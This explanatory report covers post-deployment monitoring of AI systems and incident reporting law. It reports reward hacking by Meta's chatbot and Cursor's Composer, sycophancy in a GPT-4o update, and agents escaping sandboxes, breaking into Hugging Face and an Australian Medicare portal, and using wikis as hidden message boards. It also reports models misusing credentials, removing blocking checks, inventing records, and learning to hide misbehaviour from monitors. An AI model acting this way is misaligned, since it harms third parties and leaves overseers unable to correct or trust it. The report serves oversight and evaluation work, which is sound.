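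The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests before release, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

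The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's usual measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. If users rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers' doubts were more useful because they did not come from user ratings.

OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Some users had the faulty version for up to about five days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

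OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to invite some users to try certain updates before release. Neither account gives the size of the change in sycophancy or the results of the user trial, so outsiders can't work out how large a warning the company missed.

### What users' hearts taught Meta's chatbot

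Meta measured a similar trade-off in a live experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 per cent of replies, but the reward model still predicted well how that rate would change across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95.

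The team then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes in every reply. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

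The 28 per cent increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million replies. Han and colleagues claim in their introduction that helpfulness and safety held up, but this is hard to reconcile with the 16 per cent drop in helpfulness and the decline in safety scores that they also report. Safety scores may have fallen partly because users seldom give hearts to refusals, even correct ones. The researchers kept a separate safety reward to counter this, and concluded that the moderate version struck a better balance.

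A reward model can also go out of date as the chatbot changes, because it learned from the replies of an earlier version. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) updates the reward model every few hundred training steps. An expert model grades replies from the latest version of the chatbot, and the reward model learns from those grades before training continues. This helps when the reward model misjudges unfamiliar replies, but if the grader prefers flattery, the new grades would teach the reward model the same bias again.

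Users can influence a model even if nobody trains it on their ratings. When people post a model's best answers online, developers may collect those texts to train its successor. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that training on outputs selected this way is a special case of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for what people keep and 0 for what they discard. With this kind of training, a small model more than doubled its performance on planning tasks within five rounds. But nobody has written down this reward, so a developer has no easy way to check or change it.

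### Cursor's models that retrain within hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains some of its models on live use several times a day. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

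0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25 per cent chance of being accepted.

Training makes actions that earned a high reward more likely and those that earned a low one less likely. Calculating these changes accurately requires data from the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version to collect data for the next. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came mostly from interrupting programmers less.

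Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and releases the new version if tests show no significant regression. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

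Composer also found at least two ways to game its reward. In one case, Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the agent has a 30 per cent chance of success. Trying the task scores −0.4 on average, while making an invalid call brings no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

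The other trick looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are often useful, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking them. Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was editing less and less, so Cursor changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use than in simulations, because real users want their work done and each hack becomes a bug report. This is convincing for hacks that annoy users, such as broken tool calls, but much less so for flattery, which users may reward. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 found unexpected ways to cheat on artificial training tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano adds that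 a model sometimes recognises a fake environment and tries tricks there. All these figures and examples come from Cursor or its business partners, and none of the posts includes an outside check.

### What a correction can damage

Training a model on one kind of task can make it forget another, because both depend on the same weights. If the shop retrains its agent on 5,000 refund conversations, the agent may become worse at answering questions about deliveries. The KL penalty only partly prevents this, because it is calculated on the training prompts. If none of those prompts concern deliveries, the penalty doesn't directly limit changes to the agent's answers about them. Engineers can mix older examples into the new training data, but they have to know which abilities are worth protecting.

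As with drift, an overall average can hide the loss, and this is more likely after a correction because its benefits raise the average. If delivery questions make up 2 per cent of traffic and the agent's success rate on them falls from 90 to 70 per cent, an improvement of half a percentage point on everything else would more than offset the drop in the overall average.

Training can also make the monitor that found the problem less reliable. If developers penalise bad plans in a model's reasoning, the model may learn to leave those plans out, and a monitor that reads only actions can lose its value in a similar way. Suppose a coding agent misbehaves in 1,000 of 100,000 tasks, and a monitor with 90 per cent recall flags 900 of them. The developer penalises whatever the monitor flags, and the number of flags falls to 45. The agent could now be misbehaving in only 50 tasks, or it could be misbehaving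 in many more that the monitor misses.

| | Before training | The agent stops misbehaving | A third of the removed cases change form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad tasks flagged | 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Bad tasks not flagged | 100 | 100 | 385 |
| Monitor's recall | 90% | 31% | 10% |

In the middle column, training has removed most of the misbehaviour. In the last column, the agent has replaced a third of the removed cases with misbehaviour that the monitor can't recognise. The monitor raises 45 flags in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the flags alone which one has occurred. Even in the better case, the monitor now misses most of the remaining misbehaviour.

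To find out which has happened, the developer needs a second monitor that was not used in training, preferably one that uses different evidence. The developer can also train the model on examples written from confirmed incidents instead of using the monitor's score as a reward. This gives the model less opportunity to learn the monitor's mistakes, although the monitor still determines which incidents people find.

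### Frequent updates or fixed versions

One argument for frequent updates is that they let a model learn from use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained once gains nothing from its experience after release. It proposes extracting general lessons from records of past tasks, without a reward model or human labels. The model then has no reward to game, but it could still learn a false lesson, like the shop agent that noted the wrong return period. Jackson and colleagues add that developers can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than they can simulate the programmer. Frequent updates also fix known faults sooner, and a small change is easier to reverse.

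The argument for fixed versions is that people can test them properly. Since evidence about a system's reliability may no longer apply once the system changes, Pan and colleagues want developers to treat every change that a self-improving system makes to itself as a new repair. Each change would need its own version number, fresh tests and a comparison of failures before and after. With a release every five hours, there may be 67 newer versions by the time an outside evaluator finishes a two-week examination of one.

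Frequent releases also make a serious fault more likely in any given week. If each release has a 1 per cent chance of introducing one that the tests miss, 34 releases a week have about a 29 per cent chance of introducing at least one (1 − 0.99^34). A developer that releases a large update every few months faces that risk less often, but each update changes more and its faults may be harder to diagnose. The usual checks missed the faults in GPT-4o's update and Anthropic's brevity instruction, even though neither was part of a five-hour release cycle.

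Frequent retraining suits tasks where users respond quickly, their responses closely match what the operator wants, and mistakes do little harm. Code suggestions meet these conditions fairly well because a programmer can quickly reject a bad one, but personal advice doesn't, since users may like a reply that harms them months later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds that companies usually confine reinforcement learning to one narrow, well-measured part of a larger system and leave the rest in place. A chatbot's operator could similarly retrain daily the part that decides when to offer a suggestion, while keeping the model that gives medical advice fixed until a new version has passed all its tests.

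## Testing whether the monitoring works

A month without alerts can mean that a system behaved well or that its monitor missed what went wrong. If bad tasks are as likely as others to fall within the monitor's coverage, the average number of real alerts that staff receive is

*N* × *b* × *c* × *r* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of tasks, *b* the base rate, *c* the coverage, *r* the recall on the tasks that the monitor checks and *d* the share of alerts that reach a person.

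Suppose the coding agent carries out 100,000 tasks a week, 100 of them bad, and the monitor has 90 per cent coverage and 90 per cent recall. If every alert arrives, staff receive 81 a week. One week they receive only eight. The agent may be misbehaving a tenth as often, an update may have cut the reviewer's recall to 9 per cent, or a broken filter may be discarding nine alerts in ten. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes a case in which a monitor kept recording findings but nobody received its alerts.

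The operator can tell these explanations apart by planting bad tasks itself. If it plants 50 and about 40 lead to alerts, the monitoring still works for tasks of that kind, and real bad tasks have probably become rarer. If only 4 lead to alerts, something in the monitoring has failed.

The operator can also look for signs of trouble that don't depend on the monitor. In January 2026 OpenAI described using reasoning models to find failures from users' reactions, even when the users don't realise anything is wrong. If these reactions stay constant while the monitor's flags disappear, a fault in the monitor is a more likely explanation than an improvement in the system. Reactions are less useful for detecting harm that users never see, or flattery, which they may enjoy.

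### What a clean run of tests can show

If a monitor misses a share *m* of bad cases, its chance of catching all of *n* independent test cases is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. A monitor that misses 1 per cent of cases would still pass 300 tests without a miss about one time in twenty, so 300 clean tests can't rule out a miss rate of 1 per cent.

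| Independent tests without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

Test cases are often less independent than they look. Suppose engineers write ten attacks and have a model reword each one 30 times. If the monitor always catches or misses all 30 versions of an attack together, the 300 tests count as only ten independent tests, and the bound is 26 per cent. If results for versions of the same attack have a weaker correlation *ρ*, a rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of tests by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of versions per attack. For *k* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.2, the 300 tests count as about 44 independent tests, and the bound is about 7 per cent.

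Layers of monitoring can also fail together. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail at the same time, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gave the wrong figure for their combined reliability. A developer that uses one model both to write test cases and to review them faces the same problem.

The bound also helps interpret long periods without alerts in real traffic, such as when OpenAI's earlier monitor found no scheming in tens of millions of trajectories. If the monitor caught every case, ten million independent trajectories without an alert would limit the rate of scheming to about 3 in 10 million. With a recall of 1 per cent, the limit would be about 300 in 10 million, and with a recall of zero there would be no limit. OpenAI has no real cases on which to measure recall, so it has to estimate it from artificial ones.

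### Replaying recorded incidents

In a replay, the operator feeds the record of a past incident to the current monitor and notes when the first alert appears. This tests whether the monitor detects behaviour that really happened, and how quickly. The timing is meaningful only if the monitor receives the same information at each point as it would have received live. For example, if the live monitor checks an agent at the end of each turn, the replay must do the same.

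OpenAI's account of 29 October 2026 covers tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people or models play the part of an attacker. Its best-known result comes from a replay of the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face's systems. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as believing this would have given staff time to interrupt the agents well before they reached external services.

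That belief depends on how people would have responded, which the replay didn't test. In June, OpenAI's responders had found the agents' message board and let the evaluation continue. The attack also began on Saturday 11 July, and under the rules OpenAI described in October, alerts from evaluations page staff only in working hours. An alert 30 hours before the breach would have arrived around midday on Friday if the breach came on Saturday evening, but at the weekend if it came on Sunday.

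It is also hard to say how much of the result comes from better monitors, because OpenAI had not turned on its misalignment monitors for the July evaluations. In the replay, the monitors were both switched on and improved. Running the July version of the monitors on the same record would separate the effects of these two changes. If that version also raised an alert within half an hour, the original failure happened because the monitors were off, and the later improvements contributed little to the result.

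The engineers also already knew about these incidents when they improved the monitor. Even if they never tuned it on these transcripts, they may have written its instructions with unauthorised message boards and package servers in mind. A fairer test would use incidents that came to light after the engineers had finalised the monitor's design. The escape through DNS in September, which the monitors flagged during live training, is closer to this. But people mostly learn about escapes that were detected, so testing any monitor on known escapes will make it look better than it is.

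The replay is evidence only that the October system can recognise an escape like July's when the monitor is switched on. It counts as one test because the hundreds of agents shared a message board and so weren't acting independently. One success is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95 per cent. A monitor that flagged everything would also have passed, so the operator needs to replay ordinary traffic from the same weeks and count the false alarms. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

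### Planting labelled cases in live traffic

Planted cases test the whole route from the agent to the person on call. The operator prepares transcripts of bad behaviour and mixes them into live traffic with a secret label. If an agent acts out a case, it should have harmless copies of the real tools. Recording how far each case gets shows at which stage cases get dropped, as in this illustration with 200 planted cases.

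| Stage | Cases remaining | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The probe flags the case | 190 | 95% |
| The reviewer model flags it | 171 | 86% |
| The investigating agent confirms it | 162 | 81% |
| The alert reaches the queue | 150 | 75% |
| A person judges it correctly | 135 | 68% |

Overall recall on these cases is 68 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 61 to 74 per cent. A test of the models alone would not reveal the 12 alerts lost between the investigator and the queue. These may be the easiest to recover, because their loss points to a fault in ordinary software.

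Planted cases distort the other statistics unless staff can remove them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's earlier monitor raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations in five months, and that many came from internal red-teaming. The total therefore overstates how often the monitor flagged unstaged behaviour.

High recall on planted cases may not carry over to real ones. Suppose 70 per cent of real bad cases resemble the planted ones, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of those but only 40 per cent of the rest. Its recall on real cases is then about 81 per cent (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.4). Planting another 10,000 cases of the same kind would make the 99 per cent estimate more precise but would not help estimate recall on the cases that differ from them.

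Artificial settings can also change how the monitored model behaves. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure, which it calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave better when they know they are being tested. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

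OpenAI also gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. An auditor changes the task or its environment, watches the response and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then check whether its safeguards would detect and contain each failure. Because auditors deliberately look for unusual conditions, the share of these failures that a monitor misses doesn't measure its miss rate in ordinary traffic.

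### Auditing random samples

A random audit can find kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant, but when failures are rare it gives only a weak bound on how many the monitor missed. Suppose a monitor checks all 100,000 of the coding agent's weekly tasks, catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and leaves 98,911 tasks unflagged. If auditors read 3,000 of the unflagged tasks and find nothing bad, up to 0.1 per cent of the unflagged tasks could be bad, which is 99 tasks. Recall could then be as low as 90/189, or 48 per cent.

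Auditors also need a list of activity from a source other than the monitor, because the monitor's own log leaves out everything it never covered. Bills for computing time and login records are better sources for the audit sample. In TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends using the logs of the systems on which agents act, because the agents don't write those logs. The piece counts roughly 30 incidents of unauthorised agent actions that four leading developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. It also reports that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, so an audit that found no breaches that month would have needed correcting in September.

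Reports from employees can serve as a second detector. OpenAI's earlier monitor caught everything that staff had reported. But if there were 30 such reports and they were a random sample of bad cases, the monitor could still miss up to 9.5 per cent of all bad cases. The reports probably weren't a random sample, because employees tend to notice conspicuous failures, which a monitor is also more likely to catch.

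OpenAI's October account gives no detection rates. Calculating an upper bound on missed cases from its audits of internal traffic would require knowing how many transcripts OpenAI examined, how it chose them, who judged them and how many were bad. The bound also depends on the auditors' own errors, and doubles if they recognise only half of the bad transcripts they read.

### Using independent testers

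Outside testers can question assumptions that a developer's own staff share. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, estimated how much agent activity the monitors could check. They also found several flaws that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reports that METR hasn't evaluated that claim.

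The researchers assessed the old system, as it stood on or before 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's replay concerns the new system, so neither set of results can be used to confirm the other.

What outsiders publish may also be incomplete. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The two groups couldn't independently disclose what it removed. METR had more freedom in an earlier pilot on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, no company redacted information important to the report's conclusions.

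A short round of testing is better at finding flaws than at showing that none remain. If two people find five flaws in three weeks, a longer search might find 20 more. An operator can make the result easier to interpret by planting known flaws in a test copy of the system and counting how many the testers find. If they find only four of ten, their failure to find anything else is weak evidence that no other flaws exist.

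### Running full drills

A drill measures how long it takes to contain a problem, from the first bad action until the agent can no longer act. The operator stages a breach in a test environment without warning the staff on duty, and records when the alert arrives, when someone opens it, when they decide to stop the agent, and when the agent stops. The later times matter, as the incident of 20 September shows. A person opened the alert within three minutes, but the run continued for another 149 minutes.

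Participants in NIST's May workshop recommended tabletop exercises on agent failures, according to ExecutiveGov. In these, staff talk through an imaginary incident. This can expose confusion about who may stop a training run, but it doesn't test whether the stop command works. Participants also found that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach several tools and services. A full drill should therefore check that the agent's passwords have stopped working everywhere and that any programs it started have ended.

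Staff respond faster when they expect a drill, so operators should vary the hour and sometimes stage two incidents at once. Drills are also too expensive to run in large numbers. If 12 monthly drills all end within an hour, up to 22 per cent of comparable incidents could still take longer, at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22).

### Testing again after a change

A good test result may stop applying when any part of the system changes. The operator should repeat the tests that the change could affect, but it doesn't have to repeat the others.

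| What changes | What may go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The monitored model | Its activations or reasoning look different | Probes, and planted cases generated with the new model |
| The reviewer model or its instructions | It judges the same behaviour differently | Labelled transcripts, read by the old and new reviewers |
| The traffic | The monitor meets unfamiliar tasks | A fresh random audit, and the false positive rate |
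| The agent's tools or permissions | Activity escapes the monitor, or a stop is incomplete | Coverage and a full drill |

A new reviewer can catch about as many cases as the old one but miss different ones. Suppose the old reviewer catches 360 of 400 labelled cases and the new one catches 364. The new reviewer might have caught 16 cases that the old one missed, but missed 12 that the old one caught. A net gain of four from 28 disagreements could easily be chance. Someone should read the 12 new misses before the switch, because they may all involve the same kind of behaviour.

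Tests of an old model count towards the record of its replacement only if there is reason to think that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged. If an operator ran 300 clean tests on the old model and 30 on the new one, the 30 alone give a bound of 9.5 per cent, and without such a reason the other 300 can't lower it. OpenAI acknowledges that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment.

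### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI plans to require a safety case on monitoring for every category of workload.

Pan and colleagues think a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the claim holds, and documented evidence. The claim "our monitors are effective" has none of these. The coding agent's operator could instead claim that, for internal coding tasks with the current model and tools, staff will contain at least 95 per cent of serious unauthorised actions within an hour.

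monika_j and Hobbhahn propose six claims for independent evaluators to test, of which the first three concern coverage, capability and trust. Applied to the coding agent, the safety case would have to show that monitors run wherever the agent does, that they would detect serious misconduct, and that the operator has good reason to trust the reviewer models. The evidence on trust should include cases in which the reviewer judges an agent built on the same model, since METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made agents' behaviour sound more innocent than it was.

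The operator also has to show that the parts work well enough together. With 98 per cent coverage, 90 per cent recall and a timely response to 95 per cent of alerts, the operator would contain only 84 per cent of serious actions within the hour. To reach 95 per cent, three equally reliable parts would each have to succeed 98.3 per cent of the time. Showing that one part meets that rate would take 176 independent tests without a failure. Testing the whole system end to end would take only 59 drills without a failure to support the 95 per cent figure (0.95^59 ≈ 0.049). At one drill a month, that would still take almost five years, and the operator would have replaced the model many times by then.

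A credible safety case for monitoring will rest partly on judgement. It should identify the links with thin evidence and the other protections that limit the damage if the monitor fails. It also needs an expiry rule that specifies which changes make the evidence out of date and who has the authority to stop the workload until someone has repeated the tests.

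## Legal duties and outside scrutiny

An operator that writes its own safety case also decides who can read it, unless a law or an outsider with access limits that choice. Participants in NIST's workshops saw little reason for companies to report their own incidents, but the European Union's AI Act now requires some companies to do so.

### Who has to report, and by when

The EU AI Act treats some systems as high-risk, including AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI used for listed purposes such as biometric identification or recruitment. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to monitor them after sale under a written plan, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those that pose a "systemic risk" of large-scale harm, must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission. A voluntary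 Code of Practice adds reporting deadlines for its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | Who reports | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, Article 73 | The system's provider | National market surveillance authorities, or the Commission's AI Office for some systems | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents |
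| General-purpose models with systemic risk, AI Act | The model's provider | The Commission | "Without undue delay" |
| The same models, Code of Practice | Developers that signed | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

The European Commission's *Article 73*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, sets the deadlines for high-risk systems and lets a provider send an incomplete report first and the rest later. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. Providers can avoid much of this difficulty by saving an unaltered copy of the faulty version before any repair.

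The Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, also requires an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Developers have to analyse the root cause and include related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. They must keep the documents for at least five years.

The rules for high-risk systems apply from different dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed the main requirements for systems used for the listed purposes from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) sets out, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. But the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73 kept its original date of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article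 113*.

A policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, therefore treats both articles as already in force for AI in many regulated products. That reading is doubtful because the amendments also postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Another provision applies the Act to high-risk systems sold before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. The Commission doesn't have to publish its guidance and template for monitoring plans until 2 September 2027, so a company that follows the tracker's reading would have to monitor for 13 months before the template is due.

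Model providers have a clearer duty to report, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that orders to correct a problem will outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

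The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered how providers monitor their models after release. The office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted that the Commission had not found an infringement or imposed a penalty at that stage.

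Federal policy in the United States relies on voluntary commitments, while California has addressed the subject in SB 53, Illinois in SB 315 and New York in the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. A developer that works in all three states has to check each incident against several texts.

### Nobody sees the whole system

Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a rented model, and an employer uses it to rank job applications. After the model's developer updates it, the tool starts ranking people lower if they have gaps in their work history. The developer knows what it changed but not that anyone uses the model for hiring. The employer can see the rankings but doesn't know about the update. The software firm wrote the tool's instructions but may not see the update or its effect.

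As the provider of the high-risk system, the firm would have to report a serious incident under Article 73. The deadline can start the day the deployer, here the employer, becomes aware of the incident. If the employer then took 12 days to tell the firm, the firm would have three of the usual 15 days left.

To close this gap, the amended Act requires the firm and the model's developer to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the developer will provide. Under a different rule, when a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share its technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so one line in the terms of use could leave the new provider without that help.

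A contract also can't supply information that neither party has collected. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. Arrangements such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing divide the information further.

The Code of Practice asks developers to tell downstream companies and users where they can report incidents. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the Commission if they suspect its provider of breaking the rules. Both routes depend on someone downstream recognising that the problem may come from the model rather than their own software.

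### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent ran on an unreleased model and lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance programme. The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

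| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
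| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

OpenAI found the break-in during a review of past training and evaluation runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident. If it had deleted its records after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the agency rated the impact as low.

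At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Article 73 and the Code of Practice both accept incomplete first reports.

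OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government was also slow. The company had emailed a mailbox for public security tips that staff checked once a day, so almost 36 hours passed before anyone saw the message. The agency then took four more days to confirm the flaw. Its own systems had not detected the break-in, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine that failure too, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

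None of the European duties clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. Article 73 covers high-risk systems placed on the EU market, and OpenAI's system was an internal research agent. The duty on general-purpose models is harder to assess because some legal experts think the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who says the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Even on that view, a break-in at an Australian statistics portal has no obvious effect on the EU market.

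The Code of Practice comes closest, because it covers serious incidents over a model's entire life cycle. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI became aware of it on 12 August, the five-day deadline for reporting it expired on 17 August, 24 days before the email. But it is debatable whether the breach was serious, because its impact was low. The report would also have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and the Code's section on incident reports sets no deadline for telling the organisation whose system an agent has entered.

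New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a government taskforce is also examining whether the break-in was a crime under existing law. The most useful rule for a case like this would require a developer to warn the affected organisation within days, through a contact point monitored around the clock.

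### Incident databases and direct reports

Incident databases collect accounts of AI failures from public sources so that researchers can look for patterns. They depend heavily on news coverage, so a database could not have listed the Medicare break-in until 24 September, 43 days after OpenAI recorded it.

Databases also differ in what they count. A database that includes any unauthorised access would list the Medicare case, but one that requires harm to a person might leave it out, since the agent obtained only aggregate statistics and internal file details. Databases also need a rule for counting incidents that involve many agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) describes how agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a message board between May and July. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents,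 which a database could record as one incident or thousands.

The public totals are just as hard to compare. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, while the opinion piece in TechRadar counted roughly 30 disclosed incidents across four developers. Both figures could be right, since the first is a count of organisations rather than incidents.

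An authority can learn of an incident directly from the company before it appears in the news. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying OpenAI and Anthropic both described their July incidents to the Commission before making them public. A company's report can also include the agent's inputs and which safeguards failed, details that journalists rarely have.

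However, the public may learn little from a report to an authority. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent one about the German wiki but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't check whether it came on time. In the Medicare case, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Companies also can't report what they haven't noticed, so under the Code, developers should check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases as well as their own monitoring.

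Employees can reveal incidents that a company has noticed but not reported. The AI Office has an anonymous channel for people who work with providers of general-purpose models. Its ordinary complaints tool requires a name and doesn't cover duties relating to those models, according to Help Net Security.

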